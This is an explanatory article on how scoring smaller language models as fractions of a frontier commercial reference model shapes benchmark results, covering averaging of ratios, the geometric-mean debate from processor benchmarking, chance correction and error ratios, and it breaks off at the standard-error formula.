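# Scoring smaller AI models against a frontier commercial model: what the reference does to the result

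## What does it mean to set a commercial model to 1.0?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on enormous amounts of text, that writes prose, answers questions and produces computer code. Developers and outside evaluators compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every model attempts under the same rules. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it completed correctly. Many evaluators then pick one leading commercial model, set its score to 1.0, and report every other model's score as a fraction of that score. The model they pick is the reference model, and the fraction is a normalised score.

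Amazon supplied a current example on December 1, 2026, when it released a model named Ergo. Amazon (2026) had tested Ergo and a dozen rivals on AI SWE, an internal set of software engineering tasks. Ergo solved 65.4% of them on the first attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, solved 85.3%. With Opus at 1.0, Ergo therefore scores

65.4 / 85.3 = 0.77

The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported the same two percentages. Rounding them to 65 and 85 before dividing gives 0.76, because the rounding errors in both numbers carry over into the ratio.

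Ergo's score of 0.77 is relative to Opus, so it depends on both models' results. Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks. With the same result, its score would be 0.81 if the reference were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved 80.8%, and 1.18 if it were GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous generation, which solved 55.3%.

Amazon printed the raw percentages, labelled the commercial models' columns "reference", and left readers to divide the other scores by them. It did report time and cost as ratios, with its own model, Ergo, set to 1.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese competitor, took 1.52 times as long per task as Ergo and cost 1.1 times as much.

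### The models on either side of the fraction

A frontier commercial model is a system at or near the best available performance, which its owner sells as an online service. Customers send in a prompt and pay for the answer, but they don't get a copy of the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, keep and run the trained parameters, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The Rundown AI reported that Ergo's licence lets users run, modify and redistribute the model for free, but a company with gross revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement before it sells Ergo as a service.

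Commercial developers seldom publish parameter counts, so outsiders often cannot check which of two models is larger. In these comparisons, "smaller" tends to mean cheaper or less capable.

Some smaller models are also scored against the larger model they were distilled from, meaning that they were trained on its outputs. Distillation was already common in the spring of 2023. *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) lists several cases: Alpaca, a Stanford model, was trained on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and WizardLM on 250,000 from ChatGPT. The paper warns that such models tend to pick up the larger model's style without its reasoning. A test that rewards style will then score them too high.

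Scoring is easy when a task has a checkable result, such as code that passes or fails its tests. A letter of advice or a short story has no such test, and human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that marks answers or chooses the better of two. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge receives a prompt with two models' answers and returns a verdict of a clear win, a slight win or a tie.

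### Four jobs for a reference model

People use "reference model" for four different roles, and a flaw in the model affects the results differently in each. If its score is only the denominator, each task it fails slightly raises the other models' relative scores, but if it grades the answers, it can misgrade every model.

In the Ergo example Opus is a denominator. Each model takes the test separately, and the evaluator does the division afterwards. The denominator may even differ from test to test. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, a report on an Italian open-weight model, gave the highest scorer on each benchmark the value 100 and scaled the others in proportion:

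normalised score = (model's score / best score on that benchmark) × 100

In the report, EngGPT2 scored 65.5% on an Italian version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The leader, the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 81.5%. The formula converts these scores to 80 and 100.

An anchor is a model whose answers are compared with every other model's, prompt by prompt. A human or machine judge picks the better answer. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to the anchor's, with a tie counting as half a win. If a model beats the anchor on 300 of 750 prompts and ties on 100, its win rate is (300 + 50) / 750, or 47%. A model exactly as good as the anchor scores 50%, so a win rate of 0.5 does not mean "half as good". The popular benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use an anchor.

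A model can also act as the judge without appearing in the results table. *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS's announcement of an early open chatbot, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score each answer out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Any feature of an answer that raised GPT-4's score therefore counted as quality.

The evaluator can also let a model write the answer key, the set of answers that count as correct. Another model then loses the point whenever it disagrees with the key, even where the key is wrong. Builders of training data also use a model's judgments as the standard. Ciarfaglia and colleagues describe how this produced FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The open-weight model Llama 3 70B supplied 450,000 ratings of pages from 0 to 5, and a second program learned to predict those ratings. A cut-off at 3 removed about 92% of the original material, so "educational"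 in effect means whatever Llama would have rated 3 or higher.

One model often serves several of these roles at once. For *Orca*, Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model of 13 billion parameters on 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. They then had GPT-4 compare the new model's answers with ChatGPT's, so GPT-4 was both a teacher and the judge, while ChatGPT was both a teacher and the baseline. Researchers sometimes also use reference models to select the questions. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a task qualified for the 51-task hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, if at least two of five reference model families had failed it.

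### From old servers to ChatGPT

Dividing by a reference is a much older practice than language models. The word "benchmark" comes from surveying, where a bench mark is a known point from which to measure other places, according to the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) in the guide to its latest tests. SPEC is a non-profit organisation founded in 1988. Server buyers have used its suites of processor tests for 37 years, according to SPEC (2026). *The SPEC Benchmarks*, a history of the early suites, lists five between 1989 and 2006, each with its own standard reference machine.

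The method is simple. SPEC runs each program on the reference machine and records the time. A tester runs the same program on a new machine and divides the reference time by the new one. In the 2026 suite the reference machine needed 37,556 seconds for a program that plays the board game Othello. SPEC gives the example of a machine that finished in 2,956.313 seconds:

37,556 / 2,956.313 = 12.70

SPEC then combines the ratios for all the programs with a geometric mean, so the choice of reference machine does not affect how any two other machines compare.

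SPEC, whether deliberately or not, chose unremarkable machines as its references. The reference for the 2017 suite was a Sun Fire V490, a server with a processor from 2006, according to SPEC (2024). Oracle ran the tests on it in December 2016, and the server's official result for integer speed, in SPEC (2017), is exactly 1.00. The 2026 suite uses a Lenovo server with a chip from 2019, which changes the scale. When ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, ran the 2026 suite unofficially, its scores were much lower than under the 2017 suite, and SPEC offers no formula for converting between the two.

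Like SPEC, evaluators of language models divide by a reference's result, but their reference is a frontier commercial model. Such a model is among the strongest products on sale, so most scores fall below 1. SPEC scores run well above 1 because the reference is an old machine that a new server should beat easily. SPEC's committee also includes competitors such as AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA, which have to agree on the rules, whereas a company launching a language model can pick whichever reference it likes.

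The announcement of Vicuna on March 30, 2023 applied the practice to an AI model in its title, which advertised 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS, a collaboration of students and academics from Berkeley and four other universities, marked the claim with an asterisk and described the evaluation in the note as "fun and non-scientific". The group had made Vicuna by further training Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. The training cost around $300.

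The evaluation used 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as role play, mathematics and rough estimation, and GPT-4 generated the questions. The team collected answers from five chatbots. It then placed Vicuna's answer and one rival's in a single prompt, and GPT-4 marked both out of ten. Adding up the marks gave these totals:

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna with the rival at 1.0 |
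|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513.0 | 694.0 | 1.35 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583.0 | 704.0 | 1.21 |
| Google Bard | 664.0 | 655.5 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT | 693.0 | 638.0 | 0.92 |

The headline comes from the 0.92 in the bottom row. But Vicuna's own total ranges from 638 when paired with ChatGPT to 704 when paired with Alpaca, a difference of about a tenth, presumably because GPT-4 marked answers more harshly when it scored them alongside better ones. ChatGPT therefore affected the numerator of the ratio as well as the denominator. If GPT-4 had scored each chatbot's answers separately, the ratio might have been higher or lower, but which one can't be determined from the published totals.

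GPT-4's marks support both the claim that Vicuna reached 92% of ChatGPT's quality and the claim that it lost to ChatGPT more often than not. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to ChatGPT's or better on 45% of the questions, and preferred ChatGPT's on the other 55%. The Vicuna team noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics, and called for more rigorous work.

Similar claims followed within months. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that their model matched ChatGPT on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They also found that Vicuna fell much further short of ChatGPT on reasoning exams than the scores GPT-4 gave it had suggested.

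### Why evaluators do it

Setting a commercial model to 1.0 is partly marketing, but there are also good reasons for it, and they explain why the practice has outlasted the models of 2023.

Most readers can learn very little from a raw score on an unfamiliar test. Ergo's 21.3% on Terminal-Bench Science, one of the public benchmarks in Amazon's table, sounds dismal on its own, but GPT-5.5, a leading commercial model one generation back, scored 6.3%, and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%. Describing Ergo's score as "about a third of Opus" gives readers who have used Opus a rough sense of how hard the test is, which 21.3% alone cannot.

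Dividing also puts unlike tests into a shared unit. Amazon's table mixes percentages of tasks solved with marks against a rubric (a list of grading criteria) and Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head contests in the manner of chess rankings. A selection of its rows shows what happens when Opus becomes the unit:

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Ergo with Opus at 1.0 |
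|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Tasks solved, % | 65.4 | 85.3 | 0.77 |
| DeepSWE | Tasks solved, % | 74.2 | 71.3 | 1.04 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Tasks solved, % | 21.3 | 61.2 | 0.35 |
| Code Quality | Rubric score | 32.1 | 49.6 | 0.65 |
| Briefcase-AA | Elo rating | 1615 | 1797 | 0.90 |

The last column is far easier to scan than the two before it, and it shows that Ergo's standing depends on the job, from slightly ahead of Opus on one coding test to far behind on the science test. Ciarfaglia and colleagues say they rescaled the scores so that each benchmark would contribute equally to a summary, whatever its original range. But some scores should not be divided this way. An Elo scale, for example, has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the contest results unchanged but move Ergo from 0.90 to 0.93.

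A ratio to Opus has a more practical use for buyers, because a company that already pays for Opus wants to know what it would give up by switching. The Rundown AI reported that Amazon's cloud division put Ergo at about 3.5 times the speed of Opus 5.5 on its coding test, at a tenth of the cost. A buyer can weigh those figures against nearly a quarter fewer tasks solved, though The Rundown AI rightly added that retries and human review would reduce the saving. Counts of benchmark wins are also useful to buyers. Amazon advertised that an earlier model, Nova 2 Lite, matched or beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13 of 15 benchmarks, and it gave similar counts against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, so a customer who had tried any of the three had a starting point for judging Nova.

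An anchor also reduces the number of comparisons, because each new model needs comparing with only one other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues worked with 22 models and 750 prompts. Comparing every model with every other takes 231 pairs, or 231 × 750 = 173,250 verdicts from each judge, while their anchor-based runs took 16,500. The gap widens as more models are added, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of models. A twenty-third model would need 750 new verdicts against the anchor, compared with 16,500 against all the other models. A small laboratory that pays for each call to a commercial judge may be able to afford the evaluation only if it uses an anchor.

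Testers can skip running the reference model if someone has already published its score. Amazon did this for part of its table. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Ergo's 46.2% comes from Amazon's own run, while Opus 5.5's 65.2% comes from an independently run leaderboard. The resulting ratio of 0.71 therefore reflects differences between the two testers' set-ups as well as between the models.

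## How does dividing by a reference model change an average?

Most evaluations run several benchmarks, so evaluators average the ratios to give readers one number. The result depends on which model is in the denominator. On three tests that measure tasks solved, Ergo's ratios to Opus 5.5 were 0.77, 1.04 and 0.35, which average 0.72. Dividing Opus's scores by Ergo's instead gives an average of 1.71, which would put Ergo at 1/1.71 of Opus, or 0.58. Averaging each model's percentages first, then dividing Ergo's average by Opus's, gives 0.74 from the same results.

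### The reference's weak spots count the most

Suppose an evaluation has n benchmarks. Call a model's raw score on benchmark i sᵢ, and the reference's score rᵢ. The average normalised score is

(1/n) × (s₁/r₁ + s₂/r₂ + … + sₙ/rₙ)

which is the same as

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where wᵢ = 1/(n × rᵢ)

Dividing each raw score by the reference model's score on the same test makes the average a weighted sum of the raw scores, with weights that depend only on the reference. If the reference scores 90% on one test and 9% on another, a point on the second test counts ten times as much as a point on the first, whereas a plain average of raw scores would count them equally.

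This can change which of two models comes out ahead. Take two small models, A and B, an easy test and a hard one, and two possible references, P and Q:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average with P at 1.0 | Average with Q at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 0.544 | 0.644 |
| B | 60 | 8 | 0.533 | 0.733 |
| P | 90 | 20 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| Q | 90 | 10 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Changing the reference from P to Q changes the winner from A to B. A leads by 20 points on the easy test and trails by 4 on the hard one, so B wins whenever a hard point is worth more than five easy points. A hard point is worth 90/20 = 4.5 easy points under P and 90/10 = 9 under Q. If a reference scores 90 on the easy test, B wins when that reference scores below 18 on the hard test.

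Dividing by the reference model's scores gives the most weight to the tests where that model scores lowest. Extra weight may be reasonable for hard tests, because points on them may be harder to earn. But these weights reflect only one model's weaknesses, which may have little to do with how hard a test is for other models or how much a user cares about it. Sampling noise also distorts a ratio most when the reference score is low.

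Average percentage improvements have the same problem, because an improvement of (s − r)/r equals s/r − 1. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), a paper on improving models' instructions automatically, reports an average gain of 36.1% over using the model directly, across 19 model-benchmark pairs. It warns that a pair with a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change. For example, going from 4 to 8 is a 100% gain, while going from 60 to 80 is a 33% gain.

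Real models produce such reversals too. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, tested 16 models on eight benchmarks or groups of benchmarks. One of the 16 was a small proprietary model, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, which they included as a commercial baseline. They published plain averages and average ranks, but their table of scores is complete enough to put any model in the denominator that has no zeros. Here are five of the open-weight models, with GPT-5 nano and then Ministral-3-8B, from the French company Mistral, as the reference:

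| Model | Plain average, % | GPT-5 nano at 1.0 | Ministral-3-8B at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 72.7 | 0.835 | 1.025 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 71.2 | 0.823 | 1.000 |
| EngGPT2 | 65.9 | 0.759 | 1.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.3 | 0.705 | 0.781 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.6 | 0.692 | 0.840 |

EngGPT2 trails Ministral by more than five points on the plain average, but ranks first of the five models when Ministral is the reference. This is because of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Ministral scored only 25% on AIME and 93.2% on RULER, a test of handling long documents, so dividing by its scores makes a point on AIME count 3.7 times as much as a point on RULER. EngGPT2's 49.2% on AIME becomes a ratio of 1.97, while its average ratio over the other seven tests is 0.90. GPT-5 nano did well on both AIME and RULER, so with it as the reference, the two tests have almost equal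 weight and the order matches the plain average.

GPT-5 nano's lowest score, though, was 64.4% on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. Sassella and colleagues found that on simple mathematical tasks it sometimes worked out the right answer without the tool, which BFCL marks as a failure. That partly explains the low score, and dividing by a low score gives tool calling more weight in the average. The extra weight is enough to swap two other models. Moonlight leads Llama-3.2-3B by 55.7 to 55.0 on the plain average, but Llama is much better at tool calling and leads by 0.630 to 0.627 when each score is divided by GPT-5 nano's.

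### How two models can each beat the other

When either Ministral or Gemma-3-12B is the reference, the other model looks slightly better. Gemma averages 1.025 with Ministral as the reference, and Ministral averages 1.009 with Gemma as the reference.

This follows from a general rule. For any two models a and b with positive scores,

mean(a/b) × mean(b/a) ≥ 1

Suppose there are two tests, on which the ratios of a to b are x and y. The product of the two averages is

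(x + y)/2 × (1/x + 1/y)/2 = (2 + x/y + y/x)/4

The sum x/y + y/x is at least 2 because (x − y)² is never negative, so the product of the two averages is at least 1. It equals 1 only if x = y. The same holds with more tests, because the product then contains one such sum for each pair of tests. The two averages can therefore both be above 1, but they can't both be below it. The more unevenly the two models' strengths are spread, the further the product rises above 1. For Ergo and Opus it is 0.72 × 1.71, or about 1.23.

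This excess makes the challenger look better when higher scores are better, and the reference look better when lower scores are better, as with running times. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computing textbook, gives an example in which one computer takes ten times as long as another on one program and a tenth as long on a second. The average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so whichever computer is the reference, the other appears to take 5.05 times as long.

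Computer engineers were arguing about this long before anyone benchmarked a language model. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, worked through the running times of three processors, R, M and Z, on five programs:

| Program | R | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 417 | 244 | 134 |
| F | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| H | 66 | 153 | 135 |
| I | 39,449 | 33,527 | 66,000 |
| K | 772 | 368 | 369 |
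| Average ratio, R at 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Average ratio, M at 1.0 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

M appears 1% slower than R when R is the reference, but R appears 32% slower than M when M is the reference. Switching the reference from R to M moves R from fastest of the three to slowest, even though the times are the same.

### Why only the geometric mean ignores the reference

Fleming and Wallace's answer was to use the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. The geometric mean of a list of ratios equals the geometric mean of the numerators divided by that of the denominators, so in a comparison of two models the reference cancels:

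GM(a/r) / GM(b/r) = [GM(a)/GM(r)] / [GM(b)/GM(r)] = GM(a)/GM(b)

On the five programs, M's geometric mean is 0.86 when R is set to 1.0, and R's is 1.17 when M is set to 1.0. These values are reciprocals, apart from rounding. Forecasting researchers still rely on this property. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), which compares models that predict the timing of events, uses the same cancellation to justify its relative scores.

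Fleming and Wallace also proved that no other average works. The proof assumes that the averaging rule, f, has two ordinary properties: the average of identical numbers is that number, and the order of the tests doesn't matter. It also requires f(a/r)/f(b/r) to be the same for every reference r. If r scores 1 on every test, this quantity is f(a)/f(b). If r is b, it is f(a/b)/f(b/b), which equals f(a/b) because the average of a list of ones is 1. The two must match, so f(a/b) = f(a)/f(b). It follows that multiplying two lists test by test and then averaging gives the product of their averages.

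Take three numbers, x, y and z, and write them in three orders:

(x, y, z), (y, z, x), (z, x, y)

All three lists have the same average, f. Multiplying the lists position by position gives a list with xyz in every position, so its average is xyz. That average must also equal f × f × f, so f³ = xyz, and f is the cube root of xyz, the geometric mean. The same argument works for any number of tests. Someone who wants certain tests to count more can drop the condition about order and use a weighted geometric mean, which is also independent of the reference.

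Units cancel in the same way, which helps when they are arbitrary. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) takes an arithmetic mean of accuracy scores but a geometric mean of the energy each benchmark used. Doubling the number of questions in one benchmark would then scale every model's mean energy by the same factor, so the comparison between models would not change.

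### Smith's objection

Two years after Fleming and Wallace, Smith (1988) conceded in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that the geometric mean was consistent, but called it "consistently wrong". He reasoned that a computer is faster if it finishes the same work in less time, so a summary of performance should follow total running time, and the geometric mean does not.

Fleming and Wallace's own five programs support his point. Z ranks as the fastest of the three processors because it has the lowest geometric mean, 0.85 relative to R's 1.0. But its total running time is 66,708, compared with 34,362 for M. Program I takes up nearly all the time, and the geometric mean gives Z's large advantage on the tiny program E as much influence as its disadvantage on I.

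Smith illustrated this with a smaller example, in which two programs make up 60% and 40% of a workload. Processor Y takes 10 units of time for the first and 80 for the second, a weighted average of 38. That makes it slower than processor X, which averages 28, and a third processor, which averages 32. But the weighted geometric means are 23.0 for Y, 26.4 for X and 30.3 for the third, so Y ranks as the fastest by that measure.

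His remedy was to add up or average the raw results first and divide by the reference afterwards. The reference then divides every machine's total by the same number, so it cannot affect the ranking. For the models in the first example, the raw averages are 42 for A and 34 for B. Dividing by P's average of 55 gives 0.76 and 0.62, and dividing by Q's average of 50 gives 0.84 and 0.68. A leads by the same proportion in both cases. Fleming and Wallace's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns averages of ratios and this method computes only one ratio per model.

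The dispute went on for decades. Iqbal and John, in *Confusion by All Means*, credit the best defence of the geometric mean to Mashey, who separated two situations that earlier authors had treated as one. A user who knows which programs will run, and how often, should add up the times, as Smith said. But a benchmark suite is usually a sample that stands in for many other programs, and the lengths of the sampled programs mean little. If the speed ratios in that wider population follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, then the geometric mean is the natural estimate of the distribution's centre.

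Iqbal and John checked this against 2,125 published results for SPEC's 2006 integer suite. Only 526 fitted the lognormal pattern on a standard statistical test. Most of the failures were due to one program, libquantum, a quantum mechanics simulation that compilers had begun to spread across many processor cores. Once they removed it, more than 97% of the machines fitted. The geometric mean reduces the effect of such an outlier but doesn't eliminate it. Speeding up one program out of twelve by a factor of 20 still raises the overall score by 28%.

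Researchers who test whether language models can make software run faster also disagree about which mean to use. *GSO* (2025), a benchmark of such tasks, rejects the geometric mean because a model that makes one test ten times slower and another a thousand times faster would score 10. Its designers saw models make changes of this sort. They use the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the reciprocals, and which would give that model 0.2. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) also takes a harmonic mean, of each model's speedup relative to a human expert's. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) prefers the geometric mean because the paper compares models with one another as well as with the human solution, and has no reason to treat any one of them as the standard. The choice of mean can change which model ranks first. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean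 speedup, 2.13, but GPT-6 Astra leads on the benchmark's main score, which ranks models in the same order as a harmonic mean.

### Percentages are not running times

Smith's argument depends on having a total that matters, which for running times is the total time. The closest equivalent for accuracy is the number of tasks solved. If the easy and hard tests in the first example have 100 tasks each, A solves 84 in total and B solves 68. The raw average also ranks A first, and A is the better model for a user whose work resembles that mixture of tasks.

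B has the higher geometric mean, at 21.9 to A's 17.9. Normalising by P gives 0.516 for B and 0.422 for A, and normalising by Q gives 0.730 and 0.596, so B leads by 22% with either reference. The choice of reference no longer affects the comparison, but this doesn't show that B is better. B leads because the geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores, and B's 8 against A's 4 is a larger ratio than A's 80 against B's 60. Low scores still carry the most weight, but they are now the model's own low scores instead of the reference's. For a model with A's scores, a small gain on the hard test raises the mean 20 times as much as the same gain on the easy one.

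The geometric mean can also rank two models differently depending on whether an evaluator counts successes or failures. A fails 20% and 96% of the tasks, and B fails 40% and 92%. The geometric means of the failures are 43.8 for A and 60.7 for B, so A, with fewer failures, is now ahead. Arithmetic means put A ahead either way, by 42 to 34 on successes and by 58 to 66 on failures. The problem doesn't arise for Fleming and Wallace's processors, because turning a time into a speed means taking its reciprocal, and the geometric mean of reciprocals is the reciprocal of the geometric mean. No such rule holds for turning successes into failures, which means subtracting from 100. The strongest argument for the geometric mean is therefore weaker for percentages than it was for processors.

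A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes it zero, however good the other scores are. In the results of Sassella and colleagues, six of the 16 models scored 0 on AIME and therefore have a geometric mean of 0. They include Llama-3.1-8B, with a plain average of 61%, and the Italian model Minerva-7B, with 21%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B has a geometric mean of 39 because it solved one AIME problem out of 60, even though Llama-3.1-8B did better on six of the seven other benchmarks.

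Evaluators can replace zeros with a small number, but their choice of number can change the ranking. If Llama-3.1-8B's zero becomes 1%, its geometric mean is 40.1 and it ranks above the smaller Llama model. If the zero becomes 0.1%, the mean is 30.1 and it ranks below. SWE-fficiency sets a floor of 0.001 on its ratios because near-zero values would otherwise dominate its harmonic mean. A zero in the reference's scores is a worse problem because the ratio is undefined.

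### What happens in published rankings

Ciarfaglia and colleagues, who developed EngGPT2, set the best score on each benchmark to 100 and took the arithmetic mean of each model's rescaled results, skipping any that were missing. The top scores come from three models, so the reference is a composite that no single model matches. Applying the formula to their table gives 99.5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 76.2 for EngGPT2 and 69.0 for Gemma-3-12B.

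The developers wanted the benchmarks to have equal influence, but the rescaling only gives them the same maximum, and those that separate the models more still affect the ranking more. Rescaled scores run from about 88 to 100 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 0 to 100 on AIME 2026, so AIME affects the final order far more.

Using Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b, EngGPT2 or Moonlight as the reference leaves all eight models in that same order, mainly because the stronger models in this table are stronger on nearly every benchmark. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B beats EngGPT2 on all eight benchmarks, so no set of positive weights can put EngGPT2 ahead. Two models can switch places only if each beats the other on some benchmarks, as Ministral and EngGPT2 do in the other study.

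The choice of reference does change the margins between models. EngGPT2 leads Gemma-3-12B by 10% under the published method and by 33% with Moonlight as the reference. Moonlight scored only 10% on AIME 2026, where EngGPT2 scored 70%, so EngGPT2's average of 2.09 includes a ratio of 7 from that one exam.

Two of the eight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, can't serve as the reference because they scored zero on AIME. A second table, which uses the same settings for every model, lists Llama at 0.1% on AIME 2026. This may be a typo for 10%, since the exam has 30 problems, each worth 3.3%. The difference would change a plain average by barely more than one point. But with Llama as the reference, EngGPT2's average would be about 2.5 if the true figure is 10%, and about 89 if it is 0.1%.

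In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) re-ranked the leaderboards of four collections of language tasks, replacing the arithmetic mean with geometric and harmonic means. On GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, the human baseline rose from 16th place to first, ahead of Microsoft's DeBERTa. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor, it rose from third to first. Shavrina and Malykh concluded that the usual averages had been misleading and that models had not yet reached human level.

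Their numbers don't support a conclusion that strong, because the new averages cover different tests from the old ones. On GLUE, DeBERTa's geometric mean includes its score of 53.2 on a diagnostic test for which the human row has no score. On the ten tasks that both completed, DeBERTa's geometric mean is 90.5 and the human one is 86.9. On SuperGLUE, the official average covers eight tasks, while the new ones add two diagnostics on which humans did much better than DeBERTa. Even an arithmetic average of all ten puts humans first, by 89.4 to 88.3.

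An appendix to the same paper has a fairer test, because it sets human performance to 1.0 and fills in the missing GLUE score with 76.6. DeBERTa's arithmetic mean is then 1.012, its geometric mean 1.004 and its harmonic mean 0.995. The type of average therefore determines whether DeBERTa is above or below the human level, though the three means differ by less than two percentage points. On the other two collections, XTREME and XGLUE, the type of average did not change the order, because the gaps between the entries were large.

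Newer benchmarks vary just as much in how strongly the type of mean affects rankings. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of long-document skills, ranked 26 models by arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and no model moved more than three places. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) covers 42 compact models that handle images as well as text. Its rankings under different means agreed closely overall, with a correlation of at least 0.94, but some models moved by as many as ten places between the arithmetic and harmonic rankings.

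## What does a score of 0.8 tell you?

Even on a single benchmark, a normalised score of 0.8 means only that the model completed four tasks for every five that the reference completed. That isn't enough to call the model "80% as good" as the reference.

A smaller model that scores 0.8 may solve fewer than 80% of the tasks the reference solves, because some of its successes may be on tasks the reference failed. Suppose the reference solves 90 of 100 tasks and the smaller model solves 72. The reference failed only 10 tasks, so at least 62 of the smaller model's successes are on tasks the reference also solved. A customer who switches to the smaller model would keep between 62 and 72 of the 90 tasks that used to work, or 69% to 80% of them.

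### Guessing earns points

On a test with four options per question, random guessing earns about 25%, which is the test's chance floor. If the reference scores 90%, a guesser gets a normalised score of 25/90, or about 0.28.

The usual correction subtracts the chance floor, c, from the model's score, s, and from the reference's score, r, before dividing:

corrected score = (s − c) / (r − c)

The guesser now gets 0, and the reference still gets 1. A model that scores 57.5% drops from 57.5/90 = 0.64 to 32.5/65 = 0.50.

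The formula comes from assuming that a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is then k + (1 − k)c, which rearranges to k = (s − c)/(1 − c). For the model at 57.5%, k is 0.43, and for the reference it is 0.87. Dividing the first by the second cancels the 1 − c and gives 0.50.

Many evaluators report k itself, so 1 means a perfect score rather than the reference model's score. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on tasks in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. It sets the floor at 1/n for questions with n options and at zero for tasks where the model writes its own answer. Alrashed and Orabona (2025) used the same correction in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* to compare models they had trained on different collections of web text.

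Subtracting the floor makes the scores smaller and the ratios between them larger. Alrashed and Orabona's best Hindi collection raised the corrected score from 0.080 to 0.089, which they reported as an 11.6% improvement, the largest in the paper. Their best Turkish collection raised it slightly more, from 0.194 to 0.204, but this was only a 5.5% improvement. If every Hindi task had four options, the two Hindi scores would correspond to raw scores of 31.0% and 31.7%, a relative gain of about 2%.

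The account is also crude, since a model may rule out two options and guess between the other two. A model can score below the floor, for instance when the marking program can't read its answers, and its corrected score is then negative.

### Near the top, count the errors

A model that scores 95% when the reference scores 99% has a ratio of 0.96, which is close to parity, but it makes five times as many errors because it fails on 5% of the tasks and the reference fails on 1%. Which figure a user needs depends on how serious a failure would be.

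The success ratio is the right measure if a failure does no harm beyond the missing success. That is roughly true for a programmer who asks for suggestions and deletes the bad ones. The error ratio is more suitable for a company that pays someone to fix every invoice the model misfiles, because its repair bill would be five times as high with the smaller model.

Most users are somewhere in between. Suppose each success earns $1 and each failure costs $10. Over 100 tasks, the reference earns $99 − $10 = $89 and the smaller model earns $95 − $50 = $45, or about half as much. If each failure costs $19, the smaller model earns nothing, while the reference still earns $80.

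Long jobs also magnify small differences in reliability. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and failures are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such jobs. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%. The first model's score relative to the second is therefore 0.96 on single steps but 0.44 on whole jobs.

On very hard tests, the error ratio becomes uninformative. A model that solves 2% of tasks succeeds twice as often as one that solves 1%, though their error rates, 98% and 99%, are almost the same. When scores are in the middle of the range, both ratios are worth reporting. For example, Ergo solved 0.77 times as many of Amazon's coding tasks as Opus 5.5 and failed on 2.4 times as many.

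The following four models all have a normalised score of 0.8. The last column assumes a test with four options per question.

| Reference's score, % | Model's score, % | Model's errors, with the reference's at 1.0 | Score corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 79.2 | 20.8 | 0.73 |
| 90 | 72.0 | 2.8 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 40.0 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 24.0 | 1.1 | −0.20 |

The model in the top row makes about 21 times as many errors as its reference, and the model in the bottom row does worse than random guessing.

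### How much of the ratio is luck?

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its designers could have chosen, and a different sample would have given different scores. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays for this reason. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks marked right or wrong, where n is the number of tasks:

SE(s) = √[s(1 − s)/n]

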